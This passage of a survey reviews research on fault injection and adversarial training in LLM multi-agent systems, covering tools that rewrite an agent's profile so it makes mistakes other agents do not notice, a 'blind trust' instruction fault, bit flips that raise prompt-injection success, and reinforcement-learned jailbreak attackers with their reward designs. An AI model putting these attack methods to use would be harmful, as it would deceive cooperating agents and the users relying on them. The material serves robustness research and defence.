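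The full design handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the least protected one. It also required a sealed record before closing an action, so faults in writing that record left 75 of 100 tests unresolved. Xu replayed stored model responses, so the experiment does not show whether the keys would still match when a live agent rewrites its request.

### Protections and where they stop working

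Zhou and colleagues compared two kinds of protection. One resends lost messages and discards duplicates. The other checks whether a message contains the evidence the task requires, and fetches it again if it's missing. Of the 106 failures that occurred without protection, resending fixed 67.9% and checking fixed the remaining 32.1%, with no overlap. Resending raised success from 0% to 100% when messages went missing or arrived twice, but did little for incomplete ones. Checking raised success on incomplete messages from 55.6% to 100%.

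Checking works only if someone has specified what the message should contain. The system also has to get the evidence from its source, since a copy of a damaged message has the same damage. The researchers tested the limits of this protection by letting the fault affect more of the paths that evidence could take. The table shows successful runs out of 18.

| Where the fault struck | Chain, unprotected | Chain, protected | Flat, unprotected | Flat, protected |
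|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first hand-over | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| The first hand-over and the recovery messages | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Every path for evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Final success rates can miss errors that the protection removes. In a related test, the unprotected flat system completed every task, but an agent accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of the runs. Checking eliminated those errors without changing the success rate.

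Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) built MA-Mesh, a system that protects agents as well as messages. They injected three disturbances: terminating agents at random, scrambling agents' prompts, and scrambling the outputs that agents pass on. They scrambled text by replacing, deleting or shuffling words. MA-Mesh attaches a proxy program to each agent, and all messages go through these proxies. A proxy checks whether outputs meet the needs of the agents that will use them and returns poor work for revision. If an agent does not respond in time or keeps failing the check, a separate agent creates a replacement. The table gives success rates for building graphical applications.

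| System | No disturbance | Agents terminated | Prompts scrambled | Outputs scrambled | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 70.5% | 7.4% | 21.6% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| EvoMAC | 72.8% | 48.0% | 52.2% | 63.7% | 24.4% |
| MA-Mesh | 75.3% | 71.1% | 65.3% | 67.9% | 65.7% |

The harm from a crash depends largely on whether the system can retry or restart. AgentChaos found that crashes are less harmful than truncation, but its crashes interrupt a call, which the agent can make again. A terminated agent stays offline unless something replaces it, and terminating agents harmed MetaGPT more than damaging their output did.

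MA-Mesh succeeded 49.8% of the time on web-development tasks with all three disturbances. Its success rate fell to 17.6% without output checks, to 4.1% without replacement, and to zero without either mechanism. It detected every terminated agent, since these always miss their deadlines, but failed to detect some agents whose prompts or outputs the researchers had scrambled.

Lee and colleagues also used a cloud testbed to put real strain on processors, disks and network connections. MA-Mesh succeeded in 56% to 61% of those tests, compared with 34% to 48% for the strongest competing method. These disturbances are closer to operating conditions than random word deletion is.

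In all of these tests, however, the researchers assumed that the proxies and the agent that creates replacements keep working. They also ran every agent in the main experiments on the same model, GPT-4.1 mini. Terminating agents one at a time does not test for an outage at the model's provider, which would stop the workers, the checks and the replacements together.

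## Making one agent reason or act wrongly

Interface faults damage text on its way to or from an agent that is working properly. An agent can also cause problems itself by misunderstanding its task, inventing facts or working against the other agents. Researchers simulate these failures by changing the agent's instructions, rewriting its output, or corrupting its model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how the model responds. In the shop system, they could tell the worker to miscount occasionally, change "42" to "30" in the worker's output, or flip bits in the memory holding its model.

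### AutoTransform and AutoInject

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) say they were the first to compare how differently structured systems cope with a faulty agent. They built one tool that changes an agent's instructions and another that rewrites its messages.

AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite an agent's profile, the text that sets out its role and task, so that the agent makes mistakes while keeping its normal functions. The model identifies what the agent is supposed to do, lists ways to do it wrong without the other agents noticing, and includes them in the new profile.

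AutoInject intercepts the agent's messages without changing its profile. It selects each message with probability *P*ₘ and has a language model replace a share *P*ₑ of the lines or sentences in each selected message with wrong ones. By default, *P*ₘ is 1 and *P*ₑ is 0.2, so a fifth of every message is wrong.

AutoTransform gives the experimenter little control over the number of errors. When Huang and colleagues used it to request syntax errors in 20% of an agent's lines of code, the agent put them in 1.6% on average. When they requested 40%, the average was 9.5%, and individual results ranged from 0% to 90%. AutoInject sets the error rate exactly, but its errors don't come from the agent's own reasoning.

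The two tools can also produce different kinds of failure. Huang and colleagues asked Camel to write the game Snake. In Camel, a "user" agent gives instructions and an "assistant" agent carries them out. After AutoTransform changed the assistant's profile, the game ran, but the snake moved too fast to control and the left arrow sent it upwards. With AutoInject, the program lacked the line that starts the graphics library and did not run.

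### Which structures coped best

The main experiment covered six systems and four kinds of task: programming, arithmetic trick questions, translation, and judging which of two texts is better. One agent was faulty at a time. The table gives the average loss on a 100-point scale across both tools and two underlying models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

| Structure | How the agents communicate | Systems | Average loss |
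|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7 |
| Flat | Agents talk back and forth as equals | Camel, SPP | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | Some agents discuss the task, and another directs or judges them | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5 |

Hierarchical systems also lost the least when Huang and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.1 70B, and they recommend this structure. Performance fell most on programming, by an average of 22.6 points compared with 4.7 for translation, because a single wrong line can make a program fail its tests.

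The results for individual systems suggest that a second source of answers probably matters more than having an agent in charge. On programming tasks with GPT-3.5 and AutoInject, AgentVerse and the linear MetaGPT each lost 23.2 points, while MAD lost only 8.5. In MAD, two debaters each answer the question and a judge chooses between them. Only one debater was faulty, so the judge also received an answer from a sound agent. In Zhou and colleagues' study of message faults, the supervisor of a hierarchy depended on one worker's evidence, and that hierarchy did no better than a chain. Zhou and colleagues also use "flat" differently, to mean a chain with an extra direct path rather than a discussion among equals.

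A faulty agent can also do more damage when it directs other agents. In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues corrupted agents that carry out the work, such as the coder. When they instead used AutoTransform on the agents that assign the work, programming scores fell 4 to 5 points further, or about seven or eight problems out of 164. In an arithmetic test, AgentVerse answered 14% of questions correctly with a faulty solver and critic, but only 2% with a faulty solver and planner. With AutoInject, the scores were 14% and 12%, a difference of one question out of 50.

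Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, found that an error injected at the central agent of a star-shaped system made the whole system fail every time. They model the spread of a false claim much as epidemiologists model infection. If *s*ⱼ is the probability that neighbour *j* already relies on the claim, and *β* is the chance that it spreads along one link in one round, an agent that doesn't yet rely on it adopts it with probability

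1 − ∏(1 − *βs*ⱼ)

where the product runs over all the agents whose output it reads. Agents that rely on the claim drop it at a rate *δ* per round. In the fitted models, *δ* was at most 0.025, so agents almost never abandoned a false claim once they had adopted it. By the end, 100% of agents relied on it in the star, 98% in a decentralised network and 92% in a chain.

These results are compatible with *ResMAS* (2026), which studied random agent failures and found that more agents and more links made systems more resilient. An extra link gives an agent another source when one neighbour fails at random, but a persuasive falsehood can also spread through it.

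### Which errors the other agents noticed

Huang and colleagues varied the error rates on programming tasks with GPT-3.5, where the six systems averaged 64.7 points without faults. When 20% of the faulty agent's messages contained errors, in 20% of their lines, the average fell to 60.6. Raising either share to 40% lowered it to about 53. Raising the share of faulty messages to 60% lowered it to 47.5, but raising the share of wrong lines to 60% left it at 53.8. According to the paper, the other agents notice a message with many errors and ask for a correction.

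That protection disappeared when every message was faulty. In that case, increasing the share of wrong lines from 20% to 60% lowered the average from 39.1 to 22.8, probably because AutoInject also corrupted the corrections.

Semantic errors did more harm than syntax errors, reducing the average score to 39.1 rather than 47.8. Self-collaboration lost less than one point to syntax errors because it checks its code with a compiler. However, SPP and AgentVerse lost more to syntax errors than to semantic errors.

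Agents noticed a bug in one program but accepted the same program when a comment beside the faulty line falsely said that the bug had been corrected. Huang and colleagues report that comments like this misled all six systems.

Sometimes an injected error improved the result. In one Camel run, a program for Fibonacci numbers already returned 0 where it should have returned 1, and AutoInject added another error just below. The other agent noticed only the added error and asked for a correction, but the assistant fixed both while rewriting the code. Injected errors can also stop agents from repeating themselves in a debate.

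The largest gain, 12.1% for MAD on judging texts, is at most about ten of 80 questions, so some of it may be chance. But the Camel example shows that the effect is possible, and measures that count only tasks with a successful clean run cannot detect it.

Huang and colleagues also tested two defences. The Challenger adds to every agent's profile an instruction to question what the others send. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads and corrects all messages. The table gives programming scores for Self-collaboration, which scored 76.2 without faults or defences.

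| Defence | Score under AutoTransform | Score under AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 75.0 | 73.8 |

With both defences, the system recovered 96.4% of the loss from AutoTransform. These results depend on the Inspector being sound. GPT-3.5 wrote AutoInject's errors, so the results don't show how well the defences would work against mistakes that a stronger model makes or conceals.

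### The fifteen faults in MAS-FIRE

MAS-FIRE, the framework by Jia and colleagues, covers a wider range of faults. They drew their taxonomy from earlier studies and divided it into faults within an agent (planning, memory, reasoning and action) and faults between agents (configuration, instructions and communication). The table groups the 15 faults by how the framework injects them.

| Method | Fault | In the shop example |
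|---|---|---|
| Change a prompt | Role ambiguity | The worker's profile tells it to act as the verifier too |
| | Blind trust | The verifier's profile tells it to accept whatever the worker sends |
| | Conflicting instructions | The user asks for March only and for the whole quarter |
| | Ambiguous instructions | The user asks how many orders "came back recently" |
| Rewrite output with a language model | Inexecutable plan | The planner requests a search with a tool that does not exist |
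| | Critical information loss | The plan leaves out the country |
| | Hallucination | The worker adds an invented fact about the orders |
| | Wrong tool | The worker searches the web instead of the database |
| | Wrong parameter | The worker's query asks for Sweden |
| Alter output or history with a program | Memory loss | The worker loses the messages with the corrected date range |
| | Context overflow | The worker's history is too long, and part of it gets cut off |
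| | Tool format error | The query lacks a closing bracket |
| Reroute messages | Message cycle | The worker's count comes back to the worker |
| | Message storm | The verifier receives the same count many times |
| | Broadcast amplification | The planner's request also goes to agents that handle invoices |

Jia and colleagues count the two kinds of output rewriting as one method, for a total of three. GPT-5-mini wrote the errors that required understanding the content.

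They tested MetaGPT on 164 programming problems, Camel on 251 tasks in a simulated web shop, and Table-Critic on 400 questions about tables. In Table-Critic, one agent writes an answer with its reasoning, a judge checks it, and other agents criticise and refine it if the judge finds a mistake. They ran each system on both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Without faults, every system succeeded more often with GPT-5; MetaGPT solved 99% of its problems with that model, and Camel completed 38% of its tasks.

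Not every fault applied to every system. The table gives the share of clean successes that each system kept under some of the faults, first with DeepSeek-V3 and then with GPT-5.

| Fault | MetaGPT | Camel | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind trust | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 71% / 6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 14% / 12% | 12% / 13% | 17% / 17% |
| Ambiguous instructions | 0% / 2% | 2% / 5% | 22% / 41% |
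| Role ambiguity | 24% / 32% | 70% / 61% | 91% / 79% |
| Hallucination | 23% / 45% | 71% / 61% | Not injected |
| Inexecutable plan | 44% / 56% | Not injected | Over 89% with both |
| Message faults | Over 93% with both | Not injected | Not injected |

The design of the systems explains some of the differences. A bad plan stops MetaGPT's pipeline, but in Table-Critic a judge can send the plan back. When Jia and colleagues removed essential details from an agent's output, MetaGPT kept over 90% of its successes because its agents can look up earlier messages in a shared pool. Camel, which has no such pool, kept about two-thirds. MetaGPT and Table-Critic also recovered from most badly formatted tool calls, and MetaGPT from most wrong parameters, because the tool returned an error and the system tried again.

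The low scores for faulty instructions are harder to interpret. When a vague request has replaced a precise one, an agent cannot recover the original by reasoning. It has to ask, and some of these systems had nobody for it to ask. In addition, one of Jia and colleagues' examples of conflicting instructions can be satisfied in full. It asks for 10% off orders over $100 with a maximum discount of $5, so a program can take $5 off every such order. An agent that writes this program has followed its instructions, although a careful colleague might have checked them first.

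### The Blind Trust reversal

With GPT-5, Table-Critic kept only 6.3% of its successes under the Blind Trust fault. With the weaker DeepSeek-V3 it kept 70.6%.

The fault instructs the judge to trust the answering agent unconditionally and inserts errors into that agent's reasoning. The system can recover only if the judge disobeys this instruction. According to Jia and colleagues, GPT-5 followed it faithfully, while DeepSeek-V3 often checked the answer anyway.

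Their process measurements support this explanation. The critique loop started in 82% of runs with DeepSeek-V3, and 86% of those runs succeeded. With GPT-5, it started in 14% of runs, and 44% of those succeeded. Multiplying these rates gives overall success rates of 70.5% and 6.2%, so nearly every success came from a run in which the judge had ignored its instruction. However, obedience may not explain the whole gap between the models. If the loop had started in 82% of the GPT-5 runs and succeeded in only 44% of them, the system would have kept about 36% of its successes.

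This result comes from one system and two models, which are too few to support a general rule that more capable models are more vulnerable to corrupted instructions. In MetaGPT and Camel, both models fell to 0% under Blind Trust, so those systems can't show which model is more robust. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 also come from different companies and differ in much more than capability. GPT-5-mini wrote the inserted errors, and a GPT-5 judge may be more likely to accept errors from a related model. Testing several models from one family, with several wordings of the instruction and errors from an unrelated model, would separate these explanations.

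Under role ambiguity, DeepSeek-V3 did better than GPT-5 in Table-Critic and Camel but worse in MetaGPT. The Camel comparison used fewer than 100 tasks per model.

Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with the reversal. AutoTransform lowered the performance of GPT-3.5 systems by 11.4 points on average and GPT-4o systems by 18.2, whereas AutoInject lowered it by 12.1 and 11.3. They attribute AutoTransform's larger effect on GPT-4o systems to GPT-3.5's tendency to stop following its harmful profile as the conversation grew longer, while GPT-4o kept following it. But GPT-3.5 wrote AutoInject's errors in both cases, and those errors may have been easier for GPT-4o agents to catch.

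More capable models did cope better when the fault was a false statement rather than a false instruction. In MetaGPT, GPT-5 kept 45% of its successes under hallucination and DeepSeek-V3 kept 23%, because GPT-5 more often compared what it received with the original task. But Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, found that strong coordinating agents still repeated errors from weaker agents they had delegated work to.

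The danger of Blind Trust depends partly on how the system is designed. A judge that ignores some of its instructions would also ignore good ones, so disobedience is a poor safeguard. In the shop system, developers could have ordinary code run the verifier's database check on every answer, regardless of what the verifier is prompted to trust.

### Why message faults were harmless in one study and fatal in another

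MetaGPT kept over 93% of its successes under all three of Jia and colleagues' message faults. In the chain and hierarchy that Zhou and colleagues tested, message faults caused about 97% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded to fail.

The two studies injected different faults. In one, cycles, storms and misdirected broadcasts created unneeded messages. MetaGPT's code caught all these faults without relying on a model to detect them, because it removes duplicates, detects cycles, and delivers messages only to agents whose roles require them. In Zhou and colleagues' study, most faults removed, delayed or changed evidence that the task required, and filtering cannot restore missing messages.

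Unneeded messages still do harm when nothing filters them out, as the duplicates did in Zhou and colleagues' protection experiment. A system can tolerate lost information when another copy is available, as it is through MetaGPT's message pool or the extra path in Zhou and colleagues' flat layout.

The studies also define success differently. MetaGPT succeeds if its program passes the tests, regardless of how the agents produced it. Some of Zhou and colleagues' tasks were stricter and also required supporting evidence.

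### Corrupted model weights

A hardware fault can change an agent's behaviour without anyone deciding what the agent should do wrong, as somebody must when changing a prompt or rewriting a message. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in a randomly chosen weight of an agent's model. Modern graphics processors can repair a single flipped bit in memory, but not two. The corrupted weight stayed in place for the whole run, so it could affect every reply.

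The experiments included 6,814 runs on 218 tasks, and more than 4,300 of those runs had a fault. The tasks came from three benchmarks. HomeBench tests smart-home commands, AgentDojo tests whether agents with tools obey malicious text, and Agentic Misalignment tests whether agents take harmful actions in difficult situations. The agents ran on three open models with 27 or 30 billion parameters.

Most faults did little visible damage. On HomeBench, the main model's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, but its average output grew by 51%. Most of this growth came from "token storms", in which the model repeats one token (a word or part of a word) until it reaches its output limit. Across the benchmarks, runs with token storms accounted for 96% of the extra output.

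On AgentDojo, where agents take several steps, token storms occurred in 1.3% to 11.3% of faulty runs, depending on the model. No agent recovered from one, because the benchmark ends a run when the agent makes no progress. Agents recovered from 3.3% to 25.9% of malformed tool calls, by noticing that nothing had changed or by comparing the call with the tool's required format. Rubey and colleagues report a malformed-call rate of 61.4% for Qwen3.8-27B but no matching rate for clean runs, so the model might have got many of those calls wrong anyway.

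A few faults left the agent fluent but wrong. For example, it misinterpreted a number or changed a transaction for no good reason, in a tool call that would pass any syntax check.

On average, the faults changed the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo by less than two percentage points for each model. Rubey and colleagues then repeated the benchmark with one two-bit fault that had led an agent to obey malicious text. Attack success rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% on tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. The agent completed 58% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 56% without the fault, so a test of usefulness alone would have missed the problem. The researchers chose this fault because it had already caused harm, so these results do not represent a typical fault.

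No existing prompt template imitates this kind of fault. An experimenter could tell an agent to obey malicious text, but would have to think of that weakness in advance, and the instruction would not reproduce the same uneven pattern across tasks. In a multi-agent system, the fault could also affect several agents at once. If the shop's planner, worker and verifier share one loaded copy of a model, one corrupted weight affects all three, and voting does not protect against a common cause like this. Rubey and colleagues tested only single agents.

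The experiment also does not show how often such faults occur in practice. Many memory systems detect a double flip even though they can't repair it, and may stop the program instead of letting it continue with a corrupted weight.

### Mistakes written by another model

AutoInject and MAS-FIRE both use a language model to write realistic-looking mistakes, but plausible mistakes may not be typical. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing a model's errors with students' errors. Human annotators judged 164 of 196 faulty programs written by a language model to be students' work. They also rated the model's errors as more plausible than real ones, with an average score of 4.27 compared with 3.78. But the model's errors were less varied. About 68% involved conditions or boundaries, such as a loop that ends one step early, while 28%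 of the students' programs had errors outside the named categories.

That study examined imitations of people, but AutoInject's errors look similarly regular. Huang and colleagues sorted 80 of its programming errors into seven categories with none left over, and more than half were boundary or arithmetic mistakes.

An inserted error can also contradict the text around it. Suppose AutoInject changes the worker's "42" to "30" but leaves the 42 rows attached. The verifier can find the error by counting the rows. If the worker had misunderstood "returned", it would have written the wrong query, attached the wrong rows and explained them accordingly, so its message would have been consistent. Agents may therefore catch inserted errors more easily than natural ones.

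Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that training on injected errors may not teach small models to correct themselves, even when those errors closely match real ones in form. They trained the models on worked solutions that contained injected mistakes followed by corrections. For multiplication, they wrote rules that imitated mistakes they had observed, such as forgetting to carry a digit.

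One test of the rules used 100 solutions in which a model had made a mistake of its own. The rules generated 10,000 candidate mistakes for each solution, at the point where the model had gone wrong. For Gemma 3, the candidates included the exact mistake in 99 of the 100 cases. After training with injected mistakes, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of injected multiplication mistakes, but only 20% of the mistakes made by a version trained without injected mistakes.

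Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's own mistakes depend on context in a way that the injected ones did not. Their rules placed errors at random points in a solution, whereas a model tends to go wrong at particular points for particular reasons. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may generalise better. But a shop verifier could similarly catch nearly every wrong count that researchers insert and still approve those the worker produces itself.

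## Training adversarial agents to find failures

With AutoInject and MAS-FIRE, a person chooses the kinds of mistake in advance, whereas a learned adversary finds them by trying many ways of making the other agents fail and keeping those that work. Researchers usually train the adversary by reinforcement learning, in which a judge gives the result of the model's actions a score, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring actions more likely.

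### The training loop and its objective

In the shop system, an adversary would replace the worker and send the verifier a count along with some rows. A program would then compare any count the verifier releases with the correct answer and reward the adversary if the count is wrong.

The exact reward matters because an adversary rewarded whenever the user fails to get the right answer could succeed every time by sending nothing. The developers would then learn only that the system needs a worker.

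Developers can keep the verifier fixed in order to test it, or train it at the same time to make it harder to fool. Training both sides is often set up as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. The objective is

max over *π* of ( min over *α* of E[*R*(*τ*)] )

Here *π* is the defenders' policy, the rule the honest agents use to choose actions based on what they have seen, and *α* is the adversary's policy. The full record of a run is *τ*. The defenders' reward is *R*(*τ*), and the adversary receives −*R*(*τ*). E is the average over runs, which differ because tasks vary and the models' output is partly random. The adversary tries to make this average as low as possible, and the defenders try to raise that minimum as far as possible.

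Suppose the defenders lose one point for releasing a wrong count and nothing for rejecting it. The verifier approves 10% of truncated lists and 40% of counts for the wrong country. The adversary learns to send counts for the wrong country, and the defenders' average reward is −0.4. If training then cuts the approval rate for those counts to 5%, the adversary does better by going back to truncated lists, and the defenders' average reward rises to −0.1. Ideally, training would continue until neither side could gain by changing its policy, but in practice it may stop well before then.

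Several of the systems below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model makes a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an advantage of

(*r* − *r̄*) / *σ*

where *r* is its reward, and *r̄* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of 16 attacks succeed and a success pays 1, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the adversary learns nothing. An untrained adversary often fails this consistently against a good defender, so researchers usually start by training it on examples of attacks.

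### Earlier adversaries in robot control and games

Training agents against adversaries predates language-model agents. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu et al., 2026) traces the idea through robust adversarial reinforcement learning, a 2017 method that trained a controller against an adversary applying destabilising forces. The controller became robust to real disturbances rather than to one fixed pattern of noise. Later researchers trained agents against each other in fighting games and hide-and-seek. AlphaStar, which played a real-time strategy game, trained its main agents against a league of opponents. Some specialised in exploiting the main agents' weaknesses, and others were past versions that kept the agents from forgetting how to beat old tactics.

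An adversary can also take over a member of a cooperating team. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, review work on this problem and credit the term "adversarial policy" to Gleave and colleagues (2019). They prove that when the other agents' policies are fixed, a most harmful adversary exists. The fixed agents are part of the adversary's environment, so finding the worst behaviour is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The proof does not guarantee that a particular training run will find it.

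In Li and colleagues' own model, chance assigns each agent a type at the start of a run. Type 0 cooperates. If an agent has type 1, the adversary's actions replace its own for the whole run. The others don't know who has which type, and one agent at most is an adversary. Earlier methods trained agents to do well on average over the possible types:

max over *π* of E over *p*(*θ*) of ( min over *α* of *V*(*θ*) )

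Here *θ* lists the agents' types, *p*(*θ*) is the probability of that list before the run, and *V*(*θ*) is the defenders' expected total reward. Some earlier methods assumed that every other agent was an adversary, which makes a team too cautious to cooperate well. Li and colleagues replace *p*(*θ*) with *p*(*θ* | *H*), where *H* is what an agent has observed so far. Agents can then cooperate with teammates that behave well and guard against those that don't.

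For example, the verifier might start with a 1% belief that the worker is an adversary. Suppose an honest worker's count fails a database check 10% of the time and an adversary's 80% of the time, independently on each question. By Bayes' rule, the belief rises to about 7% after one failed check, 39% after two and 84% after three.

Li and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, their approach does at least as well as the earlier one against the worst adversary, because beliefs converge on the true types. A shop question may take only three messages, so the verifier would have to carry its belief over from one question to the next. The adversary could then behave well until an important question came up. The method beat earlier defences in a simple matrix game, a foraging game and the strategy game StarCraft II, but the agents in these games were not language models.

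### AdvEvo-MARL

*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained attackers against a whole team of language-model agents. The attackers write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, and the team has to resist them while doing its normal work.

Training begins with a warm-up in which the attackers learn to imitate example attacks. To create the examples, the researchers took 1,000 harmful requests from public datasets, applied known jailbreak methods to them, and had a reasoning model write out how each attack could be constructed. They then filtered the results and used about 4,000 of them.

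Next, they trained attackers and defenders together. The attackers rewrite prompts from a starting pool, the team responds, and a judge scores the result. Safety and task success each score +1 or −1, and using the right output format earns a small reward. An attacker's reward is its format score minus the weighted safety score. A defender's reward adds its safety, task and format scores. Safety counts twice as much as task success in the first half of training and half as much in the second. The judge also looks at each defender's own response. Otherwise, a defender that wrote something harmful would earn full marks whenever a teammate removed it.

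Because of the task and format terms, the rewards don't sum to zero, although the paper states a max-min objective. These terms also determine which failures the attackers look for. An attacker earns nothing for causing a wrong answer, so this training would not teach it to make the shop report 30 returns instead of 42.

Pan and colleagues judge an agent's performance by comparing its reward with the average for its own side, which they call a public baseline. Without this baseline, training became less stable, and the defenders' responses shrank by about 13% over the last 50 steps. But the formula as printed averages within a single run, so if all the attackers get the same reward for the same final output, each one's advantage is zero. The software presumably averages over more than one run.

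The tests used teams of three agents running on Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. In the chain topology, each agent received only the previous agent's message. In the tree, two agents exchanged messages and a third summarised them. In the complete topology, all three could exchange messages. Pan and colleagues attacked the teams by altering one agent's profile, the messages or the user's instructions. They compared AdvEvo-MARL with the Challenger and Inspector defences, which Huang and colleagues had tested against faulty agents.

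The table shows results for the larger model on programming tasks with altered user instructions. The first number is the share of runs that ended in a harmful response, and the second is the share of agents that behaved unsafely at any point.

| Topology | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | AdvEvo-MARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 22.3% / 28.5% | 14.3% / 18.2% | 8.0% / 7.6% | 6.9% / 6.3% |
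| Tree | 29.1% / 29.0% | 21.7% / 27.0% | 10.3% / 22.0% | 5.1% / 9.9% |
| Complete | 34.9% / 60.9% | 29.7% / 46.0% | 17.9% / 39.6% | 14.9% / 40.5% |

AdvEvo-MARL did better than no defence in every setting, but its lead over a single Inspector was often small. It was better at keeping harmful content out of the final answer than at stopping its spread between agents. The paper reports that the share of unsafe agents stayed below 35% in all settings, but its results show about 50% for the smaller model in the complete topology. A harmful message that never reaches the user can still do damage if the agent that reads it can send email or change a database.

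The training lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 3% with the smaller model and raised it on every benchmark with the larger one, even though the training tasks were all mathematics problems.

Pan and colleagues also trained defenders against attackers that did not adapt, and trained defenders individually instead of as a team. Against attacks that changed an agent's profile, each alternative did about 12% worse on safety than the full method. Against the other two kinds of attack, training with adaptive attackers made only a marginal difference. All the tests used standard attack methods rather than the trained attackers, so they measure how well the defence carries over to other attacks, but not how much damage a trained attacker could do to an ordinary team.

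### Training against a single agent or model

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, and Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, also train both sides, but with only one defender.

| | MAGIC | AgentSafeEvo | AdvEvo-MARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | One chat model | One agent with tools | Three agents |
| What the attacker writes | A reworded request | A whole task, with tools and their replies | A reworded request |
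| Defender's reward | Safety and appropriate refusal | Safety and usefulness | Safety, task success and format |
| Updates | One side at a time | Both sides together | Both sides together |

MAGIC treats the exchange as a game in which the attacker moves first and the defender sees that move before responding. The defender should therefore have a good response to every prompt, including those the attacker rarely uses. Wen and colleagues prove that if a safe fallback such as a refusal always exists, a defender at equilibrium never responds unsafely. Training only approximates that equilibrium. For Qwen2.5-7B, training reduced the success rate of attacks from WildJailbreak, a public collection, from 70.1% to 19.8%. The model still answered 96.8% of harmless requests worded like attacks, compared with 99.2% before training.

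The AgentSafeEvo attacker has more freedom because it also writes the descriptions of the tools and the data they return. The defender attempts each task several times, earning +1 or −1 for safety and another +1 or −1 for completing the legitimate part of the task. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's average reward, so the rewards are zero-sum.

A purely zero-sum reward can produce useless tasks. Suppose the defender makes four attempts and scores −2 on all of them. The attacker earns the maximum of 2, but the defender learns nothing, since no attempt was better than the others. An attacker could achieve part of this just by writing a task whose legitimate part is impossible. AgentSafeEvo therefore gives each task a weight of

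*w* = 1 + *λ*(*σ* − *σ̄*) / max|*σ* − *σ̄*|

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on the task, *σ̄* is the average of *σ* over tasks made from the same starting material, the maximum is taken over those same tasks, and *λ* sets the strength of the effect. Tasks on which the defender sometimes succeeds count for more in both sides' training.

The attacker and defender were both Qwen3-8B. On Agent-SafetyBench, the defender behaved unsafely in 49.1% of cases before training, in 31.0% after training against a fixed attacker, and in 17.8% with the full method. About 8 points of the 13-point drop from 31.0% to 17.8% came from letting the attacker adapt, and the rest came from the weighting. The defender also got better at ordinary tasks, with accuracy on a test of chained tool calls rising from 21.8% to 48.0%.

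The attacker also improved. On 100 starting points kept out of training, its success rate against the original model rose from 55.8% after warm-up to 92.6% at the end. Against the trained defender, the final attacker's success rate was 49.8%. Its tasks also transferred to models not used in training, and the success rate against GPT-5 rose from 12.3% to 22.5%.

Neither experiment shows how a team of agents would respond. AgentSafeEvo could test whether the shop's worker obeys a malicious instruction in a database reply, but not whether the verifier believes the worker's claim that the planner approved the change, or whether the planner splits a harmful request into parts that each look harmless. Wang and colleagues leave communication and delegation between agents to future work. Pan and colleagues found an advantage in training defenders as a team, which suggests that these interactions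 matter, but their evidence comes from one system with three small agents.

### Attackers that repeat one trick

Once an attacker finds an attack that works, it earns no extra reward for finding different ones. The defenders then train repeatedly against one weakness and may remain vulnerable to other attacks.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers and defenders with GRPO in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. The attackers settled on a narrow set of ways to frame a request. The resulting defenders did well on some benchmarks, but an older collection of jailbreaks still worked against them 24% to 26% of the time, compared with 10% against a competing method. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of training attacks may explain this.

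The researchers tried two remedies that keep the attacker's choice of words varied. One raised a measure of variety in meaning from 0.30 to 0.34, but cut the attacks' success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. The other changed neither meaningfully. When they read the attacks, they found the first remedy had mostly changed the wording. They conclude that the reward has to favour new strategies, not just new words.

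*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) later reproduced the loss of variety with different models. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-mini. In each round, the attacker trained twice and the defender once. For each training session, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and received a reward of 1 for each success and 0 otherwise.

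To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other requests. A separate model turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar attacks had similar lists. Tava's measure, attack diversity retention, is

(total of *d* for the trained attacker) / (total of *d* for the untrained attacker)

where *d* is the average distance between attacks on the same request, and the totals run over the requests. A value of 1 means no loss. Tava decided in advance to count variety as reduced if the value and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 while the attacker remained effective.

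The table shows this measure for three training runs, followed by the share of first attempts that succeeded against the original defender.

| After round | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 4% | 1 / 0% | 1 / 0% |
| 4 | 1.08 / 42% | 0.84 / 4% | 0.79 / 35% |
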